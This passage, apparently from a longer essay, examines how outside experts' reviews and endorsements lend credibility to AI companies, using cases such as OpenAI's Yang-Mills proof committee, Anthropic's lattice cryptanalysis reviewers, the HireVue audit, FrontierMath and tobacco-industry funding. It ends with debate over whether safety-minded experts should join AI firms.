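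OpenAI's staff had no vote and prevailed by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees votes, so they could side with the founders without anyone having to resign. They could also refuse, and then, if Mowshowitz is right, the trustees' decision would stand. A trustee who wanted to stop something would therefore need to persuade the staff beforehand. That would require trustees whom Anthropic's researchers trust to judge whether a model is safe, and few of those researchers are likely to defer on that to a central banker or an astrophysicist, however distinguished.

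## Can outside experts vouch for one result without vouching for the company?

Anthropic's trustees would have to judge a whole company, including technical work that most of them have never done. A company can ask outside experts to judge something much smaller, such as whether one proof is correct. A mathematician can honestly confirm a proof by a company that she would refuse to join. Her check gives people reasons to believe the result that don't depend on trusting the company, and other experts can often repeat it. When experts endorse a company, they encourage people to trust it on matters that nobody has checked.

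Outsiders may mistake checking a company's result for endorsing the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the proofs that responsible companies announce survive checking, and 90% of those that irresponsible companies announce. Both rates are high because no company wants to make a public mistake in mathematics. If an outsider gives a company a 50% chance of being responsible, a proof that survives checking should raise that to about 51%. If the outsider instead treats the reviewers as if they had joined the company, and uses the 60% and 20% rates from the earlier example, the estimate rises to 75%. The review doesn't justify the extra 24 points, even though the reviewers did their work properly and never discussed the company's conduct.

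### OpenAI's Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described this and two other new results as "raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to be "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them.

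David Gross, who shared a Nobel prize for work on the strong force, chaired the five-member committee for Yang–Mills. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem. OpenAI could hardly have found better judges, but it still chose whom to approach. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, quotes OpenAI's admission that choosing the first shepherds "necessarily shapes who gets involved first".

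The members did not mention pay in their statements of 3 and 25 November. Other mathematicians had already complained about unpaid work for AI companies. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* criticised a contest at Caltech for which Anthropic and OpenAI were supplying $2 million in AI credits. It accused the companies of treating mathematics as an "advertising opportunity" and leaving mathematicians to verify the results without pay or credit. Unpaid reviewers have no fee to lose if they criticise a company, but the company gets weeks of expert work free.

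OpenAI had asked for help in understanding the result, and the committee turned this broad request into narrower questions. The proof was written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean establishes that the proof proves the formal theorem, but people still have to judge whether that theorem is the one the company announced. Pearl reports that readers of OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem had worried that Lean had verified a weaker statement. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically.

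The committee found a problem of this kind. In Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the members explained that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. OpenAI had said it did not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, but that did not credit the people whose work the model had used.

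The committee also controlled publication, which companies seldom allow. It first held the material back because it thought it should check an unexpected claim before distributing it. As of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues planned to release the Lean proof once they had checked that its definitions matched the standard ones. Mathematicians objected to the wait. Lausson reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the next week, but that 1,147 pages would have to wait. The Lean proof came out on 10 November, but Lausson noted in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026) that part of the material was still missing.

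For those two weeks OpenAI benefited from its announcement and the committee's names, while nobody else could look for mistakes. The company could gain without a favourable verdict, because the news that a Nobel laureate was studying the proof already made it look serious. The committee also drew press attention, and after headlines about a "secret proof" the reviewers had to answer for a delay in checking a claim that OpenAI had chosen to announce early.

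On 25 November the committee released everything else it had. The members still thought a short, fixed delay was useful because it would let reviewers publish the material with an account of what it established. But they decided that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and proposed that a professional society hold an open discussion. Until then, they would not delay releases. They marked each new item as unassessed, listed the problems they knew of, and wrote that the release was "not an endorsement of this material".

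The members also offered to review other people's work on the theory, so they were not acting only for OpenAI. Their verdict left out a complaint about the company's conduct. Pearl reports that an advisory group OpenAI had worked with had spoken out against private companies using unreleased models to achieve breakthroughs. Confirming that a proof is correct does not settle whether a company should have kept the model that wrote it to itself.

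### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm found by unreleased Claude models. In theory, it attacks some of the mathematical problems behind new American encryption standards, which involve structures called module lattices. The same day, 21 cryptographers calling themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published their assessment of the algorithm.

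It is less clear who convened this group. CIRG lists members from universities and companies, who serve in a personal capacity, but does not name its founders or funders. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group on X and then clarified that it was independent and "not an Anthropic group", as Otto reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026). Otto also found nothing on the group's website about how it would choose cases or publish its findings.

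Anthropic had sent its results to several of the members on 16 November, which gave them two weeks. It also sent drafts to the US government. The company decided when to publish its papers, and according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, claims that Anthropic postponed them twice. The cryptographers published on their own website. They did not say what Anthropic had asked them to do, or whether it had asked for a verdict.

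CIRG concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more computation than the best earlier attacks on the standards, which are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The group expected others to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would make it practical. It recommended continuing the move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, using the strongest settings an application can support, and standardising alternatives based on different mathematics.

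Members had a closer interest in the standards than in Anthropic. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design both of the schemes that the attack concerns, so a finding that they remained secure was also good news for his own work. Excluding such people would leave a less competent group, because those who know a system best have often helped to build it. Readers could also check the conclusion elsewhere. A day later, Ryan (2026) also concluded that the algorithms did not break lattice-based cryptography, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits.

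Part of the assessment did depend on trusting Anthropic. The company had told the group that it found no better attack on unstructured lattices, another basis for encryption. The cryptographers counted this, along with Anthropic's new proofs about such lattices, as meaningful evidence that systems built on them are secure. Anyone can check a proof, but outsiders can't judge a failed search without knowing how thorough it was. The group seems to have recognized this, because it urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. It also welcomed such research by AI companies "with responsible disclosure of the results", which is mild approval of how Anthropic had behaved.

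The group affected the news before publishing anything. On 28 November, *The Guardian* had reported rumours that AI companies were holding significant findings about encryption. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, recalls that the announcement of the group set off further speculation. When distinguished cryptographers gather to review something, people reasonably infer that it matters, even if the cryptographers then advise them not to panic.

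Anthropic did not claim much more than the reviewers. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes its statement that the results had no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", and the company admitted to being somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. Otto's report included the group's warning about improvements. But Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026), an AI-generated article on a cryptocurrency site, announced that the group had confirmed "Zero Impact on Bitcoin", although the cryptographers had not mentioned Bitcoin. The attack does not affect Bitcoin, which doesn't use lattices. But the cryptographers had warned that existing encryption systems would fall to far smaller quantum computers than this attack needs. Bitcoin's elliptic-curve signatures have that weakness,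 so the warning was a reason for concern, while a reader who trusted the headline would have been reassured.

### HireVue and FrontierMath

Two older cases show how a company or its audience can treat a much weaker check as proving more than it does. HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' video interviews. In 2019 privacy campaigners complained to the Federal Trade Commission about its analysis of applicants' faces. The company commissioned an audit from the firm of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and well-known critic of unfair algorithms. In January 2021 HireVue publicised the audit, together with its decision to stop analysing faces, and quoted the audit's conclusion that the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

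Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected that it did not support such a general claim. The auditors had examined one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, but not the facial analysis that had caused most of the criticism. HireVue had paid for the audit, agreed its scope and controlled access to the report, which people had to request and could use only on the company's terms. O'Neil's reputation as a critic made the publicity more persuasive, much as Ernst Wynder's had for Philip Morris, but few readers would learn how little her firm had been hired to examine.

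New York City later took some of these choices away from companies. A law that the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The city prescribes how auditors compare results by sex and race, so an employer cannot pick an easier question. But employers largely decide whether the law covers their software. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for the audits of 391 employers and found 18.

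The FrontierMath dispute was about a test of AI models that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The test is a set of unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, looked at some of the problems and called them extremely hard. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose in its paper that OpenAI had supported the work until after this announcement.

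Many of the mathematicians learned of OpenAI's role in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained online. OpenAI had paid for the problems, had access to most of them and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and said Epoch should have pressed harder for the right to tell contributors. Six contributors told Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, that they had not known about OpenAI's special access, and most were unsure they would have taken part if they had.

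Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But the mathematicians had vouched only for the problems' difficulty, and that made a score OpenAI had measured itself look more impressive. Epoch later published who owned the problems and who could see them, and set aside some whose solutions OpenAI could not see. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This gave readers a figure that did not come from the company selling the model. The gap did not prove that OpenAI had misreported its own score, since the company had used a different version of the model with more computing power on a somewhat different set of problems.

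### What made a verdict hard to misuse

| Verdict | Question | Published text | Could others repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills proof | Is the proved theorem the one OpenAI announced? | Public, with criticisms | Yes, once the committee released the proof |
| Lattice attack | Does it threaten the current standards? | Public, with warnings | Yes, the papers are public |
| HireVue audit | Is one kind of assessment fair? | On request, on HireVue's terms | No, the software and applicants' data are private |
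| FrontierMath score | How many of the problems does o3 solve? | Funder undisclosed for six weeks | Partly, because Epoch could test the released model |

A narrow question helps experts give a definite answer, but the audience also needs to see how narrow the question was. The HireVue audit answered a narrow question, and the publicity still misled people because it left out the limits. To prevent this, reviewers need to publish their full review themselves, including what they did not examine and what they disliked. Anyone who doubted the Bitcoin headline could read the cryptographers' two pages and find no mention of Bitcoin.

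Publication also makes selective quotation riskier for the company. If OpenAI advertised that Gross's committee had accepted its proof, a critic could quote the committee's sentence about uncredited work. The committee and the cryptographers didn't need the company's permission to publish such a sentence, whereas O'Neil's firm had a client.

Reviewers' reputations matter most while the evidence is private and less when others can repeat the check. Once the Lean proof was public, a doctoral student could run it and compare its definitions with the textbook's, and an error that Gross had missed would count against the proof despite his fame. Medical journals' rules on registering trials and sharing data protect readers in a similar way.

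Many of the claims AI companies most want people to believe are more like HireVue's than like a theorem. Outsiders judging whether a model is safe to release often cannot run the necessary tests, may not have the model, and may have to rely on the company's own definition of "safe". Experts can still check such a claim if the company gives them the model and the right to publish. Without that access, their approval is mostly evidence that they trust the company.

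## How far does the comparison with tobacco and medicine hold?

Researchers who need access to a company's models or data often take its money as well. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa, of Harvard Medical School, compared technology companies' dealings with universities to those of cigarette makers. The title adapts the name of Project Whitecoat, through which Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke.

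### The Grey Hoodie Project

The brothers argued that tobacco companies funded universities to look socially responsible, to influence what universities did, to influence what scientists studied, and to find sympathetic academics they could use. The brothers then asked whether fourteen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gained the same things.

The comparison holds best for public image. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, the tobacco industry's lawyers showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that its research council had supported. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg assured the US Senate that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others had by then founded the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with universities and campaign groups. Some of the outside members concluded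 that they had no power in it and mainly gave it respectability.

The comparison is weaker for companies' influence on universities' decisions. Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from a law conference in Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. In the technology example, all but one of the ethics workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser with a past or present tie to a large technology company. Such ties could narrow the discussion, but they are not retaliation.

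As for individual scientists, the brothers cited leaked documents in which Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone", and a former member of Google's policy staff who admitted using a professor to influence policy. They did not claim that the companies had planned to distort research. Historians know the tobacco companies' motives because lawsuits opened their files, but no lawsuit had opened the technology companies' files in the same way. The brothers argued that money affects research even if nobody intends it to, because academics learn which questions win grants.

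"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. It could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 had at some point won a grant or award from one of fourteen technology companies. That is 52% of those with known funding and 29% of all the professors. The paper also reported that 58% of AI ethics faculty were "looking to Big Tech for money". This figure refers to the 19 of 33 professors with known funding and at least one AI ethics paper who had ever received such an award. Another 16 ethics professors had published too little about their funding to classify, so the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

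In the same tables, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had received company money, which is also 58%. The companies funded AI researchers in general and do not seem to have singled out ethicists, who were as dependent as their colleagues. When the brothers added doctoral funding and past jobs, 32 of the 33 ethics professors had some tie, but this measure counts an internship years ago the same as a large current grant. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), he said he could not assume that he had escaped the company's influence.

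Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reported that academics at one conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Other readers thought peer review would protect research from its funders. The brothers replied that medicine also had peer review but had not relied on it to deal with tobacco money. Their reply is a good one, since scientists had also reviewed most of the tobacco council's grants.

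The choice of tobacco is harder to defend. The brothers wrote openly that they wanted to use readers' "negative gut reaction" to make them think about conflicts of interest. The comparison may get the attention of a complacent profession, but it also suggests that technology companies know their products kill and are lying about it. The brothers acknowledged that most people thought these companies had done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is much harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking.

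### Newer counts of industry ties

Later studies have used larger samples than the four universities. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a minimum, since they exclude any funding that authors did not acknowledge.

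Counting authors' employers gives higher numbers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found a company author on 28% of 58,687 papers on language technology, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Companies wrote fewer than 3% of the papers alone, so most of the papers with company authors were collaborations with universities. Across five broader AI conferences, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with a company author had dropped noticeably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Companies may simply be publishing less in places where outsiders review their work, and Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that they increasingly use their own channels.

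According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), AI companies publish fewer papers on generative AI than universities do, but other researchers cite theirs far more often, particularly their safety research on how to align models with people's intentions and test them before release. The companies therefore produce much of the science that outsiders would use to judge them, much as drug makers run many of the trials of their own drugs.

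It is much less clear how often AI researchers declare their ties. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the main language-technology conferences don't require a conflict-of-interest statement, although academic journals require one from the same researchers. The best evidence on undeclared ties comes from a study of social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent funding, employment or collaboration with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. By the journals' own time limits, 49% of the papers had a tie recent enough to declare, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

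Some of these ties are slight, such as having once written a paper with a company's employee, and an author might not consider that a conflict. Social media researchers also depend on the platforms for data, whereas many AI researchers can study models that anyone can download. The rate among AI researchers could therefore be lower. But the study probably also missed a lot of funding. It compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

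The ties were also concentrated. Only 21% of the authors had any, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of all years of company support. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed AI rules, similarly concluded that the risk of companies controlling what regulators know comes from a small set of organisations that repeatedly submit their own evidence, not from industry as a whole. An outsider therefore learns more from a particular expert's record than from the average for the field.

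Seventeen authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in 2024, which called for strong evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of them had company roles that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded technology firms. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Casper and his co-authors disagree with the article's argument, but readers needed to know about these roles whether or not they agreed with it.

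### Where the charge of ethics washing comes from

The term "ethics washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which in turn follows "whitewashing". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines it as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in 2019 after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where his task was to draft "red lines" for the technology. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported his view that companies had built an "industry" of ethics washing.

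Metzinger called the group's guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Outsiders had trouble judging how independent the 52 members were. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused to release their declarations of independence because these contained personal data.

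Terah Lyons, then director of the Partnership on AI, defended companies' ethics work in VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*, saying that changing the behaviour of large technology companies takes time. This is plausible, but a critic could not tell a slow success from a failure unless the Partnership said in advance what it expected to change and by when.

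Other replies defend ethics more than they defend companies. Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) agreed that companies misuse the word "ethics", but objected to "ethics bashing", which treats moral philosophy itself as part of the trick. A later version, in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), gives examples of the misuse, such as hiring philosophers who have little power over company policy. Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) added that ethics need not always oppose AI, and that people can excuse themselves by blaming the technology.

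Harcourt compares ethics washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. The example of the tobacco industry's advisory board suggests that the advisers may be honest. A company can get the same result by asking honest experts to review only a small part of its work and then announcing that experts have reviewed its work.

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade argue in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that an ethics office is not merely symbolic if it has power inside the organisation. This test is more useful than guessing at managers' motives, provided that power includes more than formal rights. Axon's ethics board had no such rights, yet the company followed its advice on face recognition in 2019. The test also has to be applied to each question separately, since the same board could not stop the Taser drone.

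### The three industries side by side

| | Tobacco | Medicines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the endorser's name supports | The claim that the harm is unproven | The use of a particular drug | The company's character, and sometimes a product |
| Who must be persuaded | Smokers, juries, legislators | Doctors and writers of treatment guidelines | Officials, investors, staff, customers |
| How the endorser is paid | Research grants, consulting fees | Fees for talks and advice, travel, meals, research money | Salaries, shares, fees, grants, sometimes nothing |
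| Are payments public? | Some grants were; other ties emerged through lawsuits | Yes, in an American register | For directors and a few others |
| Is the science settled? | Yes, by 1964 at the latest | Often, for one drug and one disease | No, for the gravest risks |
| What the product does for people | Feeds an addiction | Treats and cures disease | A great deal of good, with disputed harms |

Drug companies could measure the effect of their endorsers by tracking prescriptions. An AI company that appoints a former minister has no comparable measure, so it can't drop ineffective endorsers as quickly or choose new ones as precisely. But few ministers or investors can evaluate an AI model the way a doctor can evaluate a drug trial, so they depend more on endorsers they trust.

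Scientific agreement also protected the public against tobacco advisers, at least in principle. A smoker who distrusted the industry's council could consult the Surgeon General. But specialists disagree about whether AI might cause a catastrophe, and a company can find distinguished people who sincerely hold almost any view.

Casper and his co-authors think this uncertainty encourages an old tactic, which is to ask for more evidence before governments act. They print three unlabelled quotations that do this and challenge readers to identify them. One is from a cancer doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI bill. The quotations sound alike, but the doctor was wrong because strong evidence against smoking already existed in 1965, and similar wording doesn't show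 that the letter was wrong too. Their better argument is that governments can require companies to produce evidence, for instance by testing and documenting their models, without first settling how large the danger is.

### When the company agrees that its product is dangerous

The tobacco comparison is weakest on what the companies say about the dangers of their products. Cigarette makers spent decades denying a harm they acknowledged in private. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anthropic also chose Paul Christiano, a specialist in that risk, as one of its first trustees.

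When Kenneth Warner asked the tobacco industry's advisers whether smoking caused lung cancer, any adviser who said yes was contradicting their sponsors. If he asked AI companies' advisers whether AI was dangerous, many would say yes, but so would the companies, so the answer would not distinguish an independent adviser from a compliant one. To tell them apart, he would have to ask whether the adviser thinks the company should be building the technology, and what the company did the last time the adviser objected.

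A company's warnings are also weak evidence of its good character, because a careless company might give them too. Warnings make its products sound powerful and suggest that responsible people had better build them first. They are stronger evidence when the company loses something by giving them. Mohamed Abdalla doubted the sincerity of firms that resist regulation on the grounds that America must beat China to powerful AI, but also oppose limits on hiring foreign researchers. He argued that they would accept such limits if the technology were so sensitive. A company could consistently hold both positions if it believed that foreign talent helps America more than leaks help China. But Abdalla was right to compare what companies say about the danger with the restrictions they are willing to accept.

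The claim that a company can be trusted with the danger is also nearly impossible to test in advance. Casper and his co-authors note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the disaster of 1986. A shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight would still get through nine flights about 5% of the time, so nine successes cannot rule out a risk that high with the usual 95% confidence. A drug trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a side effect can rule out any risk of it above about 0.1%. To give the same assurance about catastrophes, an AI company would need some 3,000 releases without one, and all the models would have to be equally risky, but each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

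An endorser who vouches for an AI company's character offers assurance on a question that evidence cannot settle. Parke-Davis's speakers were endorsing a drug, gabapentin, for which evidence could be obtained, though the company chose not to publish some of it. An AI company's trustees may have seen all the available evidence and still not know how its managers would behave if a dangerous model were also worth a great deal of money.

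The tobacco comparison fits better for harms that are already occurring. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites four Meta employees who gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta said that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. The paper also compares the statistical standards used in studies of Meta's platforms. A study by the company's own researchers accepted a benefit to users' well-being at a lenient threshold, a p-value below 0.1. In a collaboration on the 2020 American election, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers treated this effect as not significant because correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076.

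Correcting for many tests is good practice and doesn't imply that anyone was dishonest. But a reader who saw only the conclusions would think that the platform helped people and did not affect the vote, even though the evidence for an effect on votes would have met the standard used for the benefit. A company can speak frankly about a future catastrophe while its research understates a present harm, and an adviser known for worrying about catastrophe may be less able to notice that harm.

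### Which lessons carry over

The lesson from tobacco and medicine that best applies to AI does not assume bad faith. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their colleagues discuss "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose honest views already suit them, without trying to change those views. The money helps those scientists publish and win promotion, so their views become more prominent. AI companies can do the same with experts who fear AI. Those who think careful companies should lead the field are more likely to be asked to work with a company, and to accept, than those who think nobody should build AI. The worried experts inside the companies will then give outsiders a skewed picture of their profession, as drug makers' chosen speakers did, even if no company asks anyone to change their mind.

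Medicine's experience with disclosure also carries over, because the counts suggest that voluntary declarations miss most ties. Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify 118 of the 267 professors they studied, and they wanted every researcher to post their complete funding online. A compulsory register would work better, since companies would report the payments and anyone could compare those reports with the researchers' own declarations. As the Sunshine Act has shown, it would expose payments more reliably than it would reduce them.

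Complete separation from industry suits tobacco better than AI. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests, and epidemiologists could count smokers' deaths without Philip Morris's help. But researchers need the maker's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. The brothers recognised this and hoped that laws would give unaffiliated academics access. Until such laws exist, a strict ban on contact would leave the closest study of the most powerful models to the companies' own staff.

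As a compromise, the brothers proposed separating AI ethics from computer science, as bioethics is separate from medicine. Researchers working on technical problems could still take company money, but those studying the technology's effects on society could not. But safety testing falls into both categories, because it is technical work whose results help decide whether a product should be sold. Bioethics itself also has critics. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a polemic by Biopolitical Philosophy, places both fields in one tradition of philosophers who defend the rich and powerful. Mohamed Abdalla admitted that he knew bioethics mainly through its dealings with tobacco.

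Separation from AI companies makes more sense for officials than for researchers. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study of how AI companies influence regulation, draws on campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies to recommend binding rules for dealings between government and industry. A regulator needs to hear from AI companies, but it can do this in recorded meetings, without employing their advisers or letting its own staff go straight to jobs at those companies.

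A clinical trial cannot test a company's character, but AI companies could copy medicine's practice of registering trials before the results are known. Before training a model, a company could state which test results would make it stop and which outsiders would check them. Several companies already publish such thresholds, though they can rewrite them. An outside expert could then report whether a company had kept a rule it set before it knew what it would have to give up.

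## Should a worried expert join or refuse?

Paul Christiano has faced this choice several times. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, became one of Anthropic's first trustees in 2023, and left in 2024 to test AI models for the American government. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. Both men think people could soon lose control of AI permanently, but Bengio thinks those who share this fear do more good outside the companies.

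### The case for joining

Christiano's first reason is how fast AI might progress. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI systems might be able to do all the work of AI research within several months or several years. Each generation could then help build the next. He thought six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

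If he is right, regulators and critics would learn of the most important decisions after a company had made them, while a director can hear of a worrying test result in time to act on it. Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he thought a single company could do a lot on its own, for instance by slowing down or publishing its evidence about risk.

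OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, gave him a seat on its board and on its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. He is a non-voting observer on the board of the business. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, which makes his position sound stronger than it is. He remains a senior technical adviser at the government's AI testing centre but will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the government has lost one of its most experienced evaluators.

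An expert who declines a seat also has to consider who will fill it. By October 2026, for example, after Christiano had left Anthropic's trust, it had no specialist in AI risk. The remaining trustees may be as careful as Christiano, but they would find it harder to tell whether a safety test had measured the right thing.

People who work inside a company can also speak out. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, key colleagues who stayed at the company publicly agreed with him that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

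Less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A worried expert would hope to achieve this by joining, but outsiders cannot tell whether Christiano had any part in it. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider push within the industry to slow down, so OpenAI had other reasons to withhold the model. The committee's proceedings are confidential, and a director who had stopped the release would probably not be free to say so.

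### The case for refusing or leaving

A company gets the benefit of an expert's name on the day it announces the appointment, before the expert has attended a meeting. The OpenAI Foundation introduced Christiano as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". He had written that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices", but the announcement did not include this. An official who hears only that a prominent expert worried about AI has joined OpenAI's safety committee may reasonably think better of the company.

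The argument that someone else would fill the seat is weaker when an expert lends a company a rare reputation. Another director might have brought similar skills to the committee, but few people have Christiano's standing among those who worry about AI. If he had refused, OpenAI could not easily have found someone else who reassured them.

AI companies make the same argument about themselves. Anthropic has long maintained that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be among those building it. Bengio (2026) observed that each American company thinks it must build the technology first because only it will use it morally, and he rejected the argument. If every careful person joins a company to keep out someone worse, careful people may end up working for every company in a race they all think is dangerous.

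Bengio published his appeal on 8 October in Transformer, an online publication about AI, and addressed it to researchers who had trained with him or on his work. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their aim of making the next model easier to ship.

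Bengio's evidence that judgement drifts came largely from his own life. He wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue research he loved. In an earlier essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled feeling good about his work while "somehow looking the other way". He spent those years mainly at a university, so refusing a company's offer does not protect an expert from this kind of reasoning. But a salary, friendly colleagues and a shared deadline probably make it harder to resist.

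People who have left Anthropic describe something similar. Bengio quoted Coxon, who told Time that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at the company, left in February 2026 and said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (CNN, 2026). People who resign are likely to be the least comfortable with their employer, so their accounts may not be typical.

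Christiano's ties to the industry predate both appointments. He was once a close friend and housemate of Dario Amodei, according to Financial News. Such friendships help an expert learn what is happening inside a company, but also make it more painful to accuse that company of recklessness.

Christiano also posted his statement on LessWrong as *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, and some readers objected to his decision. One wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The critic resigned from Constellation, an AI safety organisation where Christiano's views are influential. Other readers said he had softened his tone because he was now a director, though one of them still found the statement starker than his earlier writing.

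### What insiders may say

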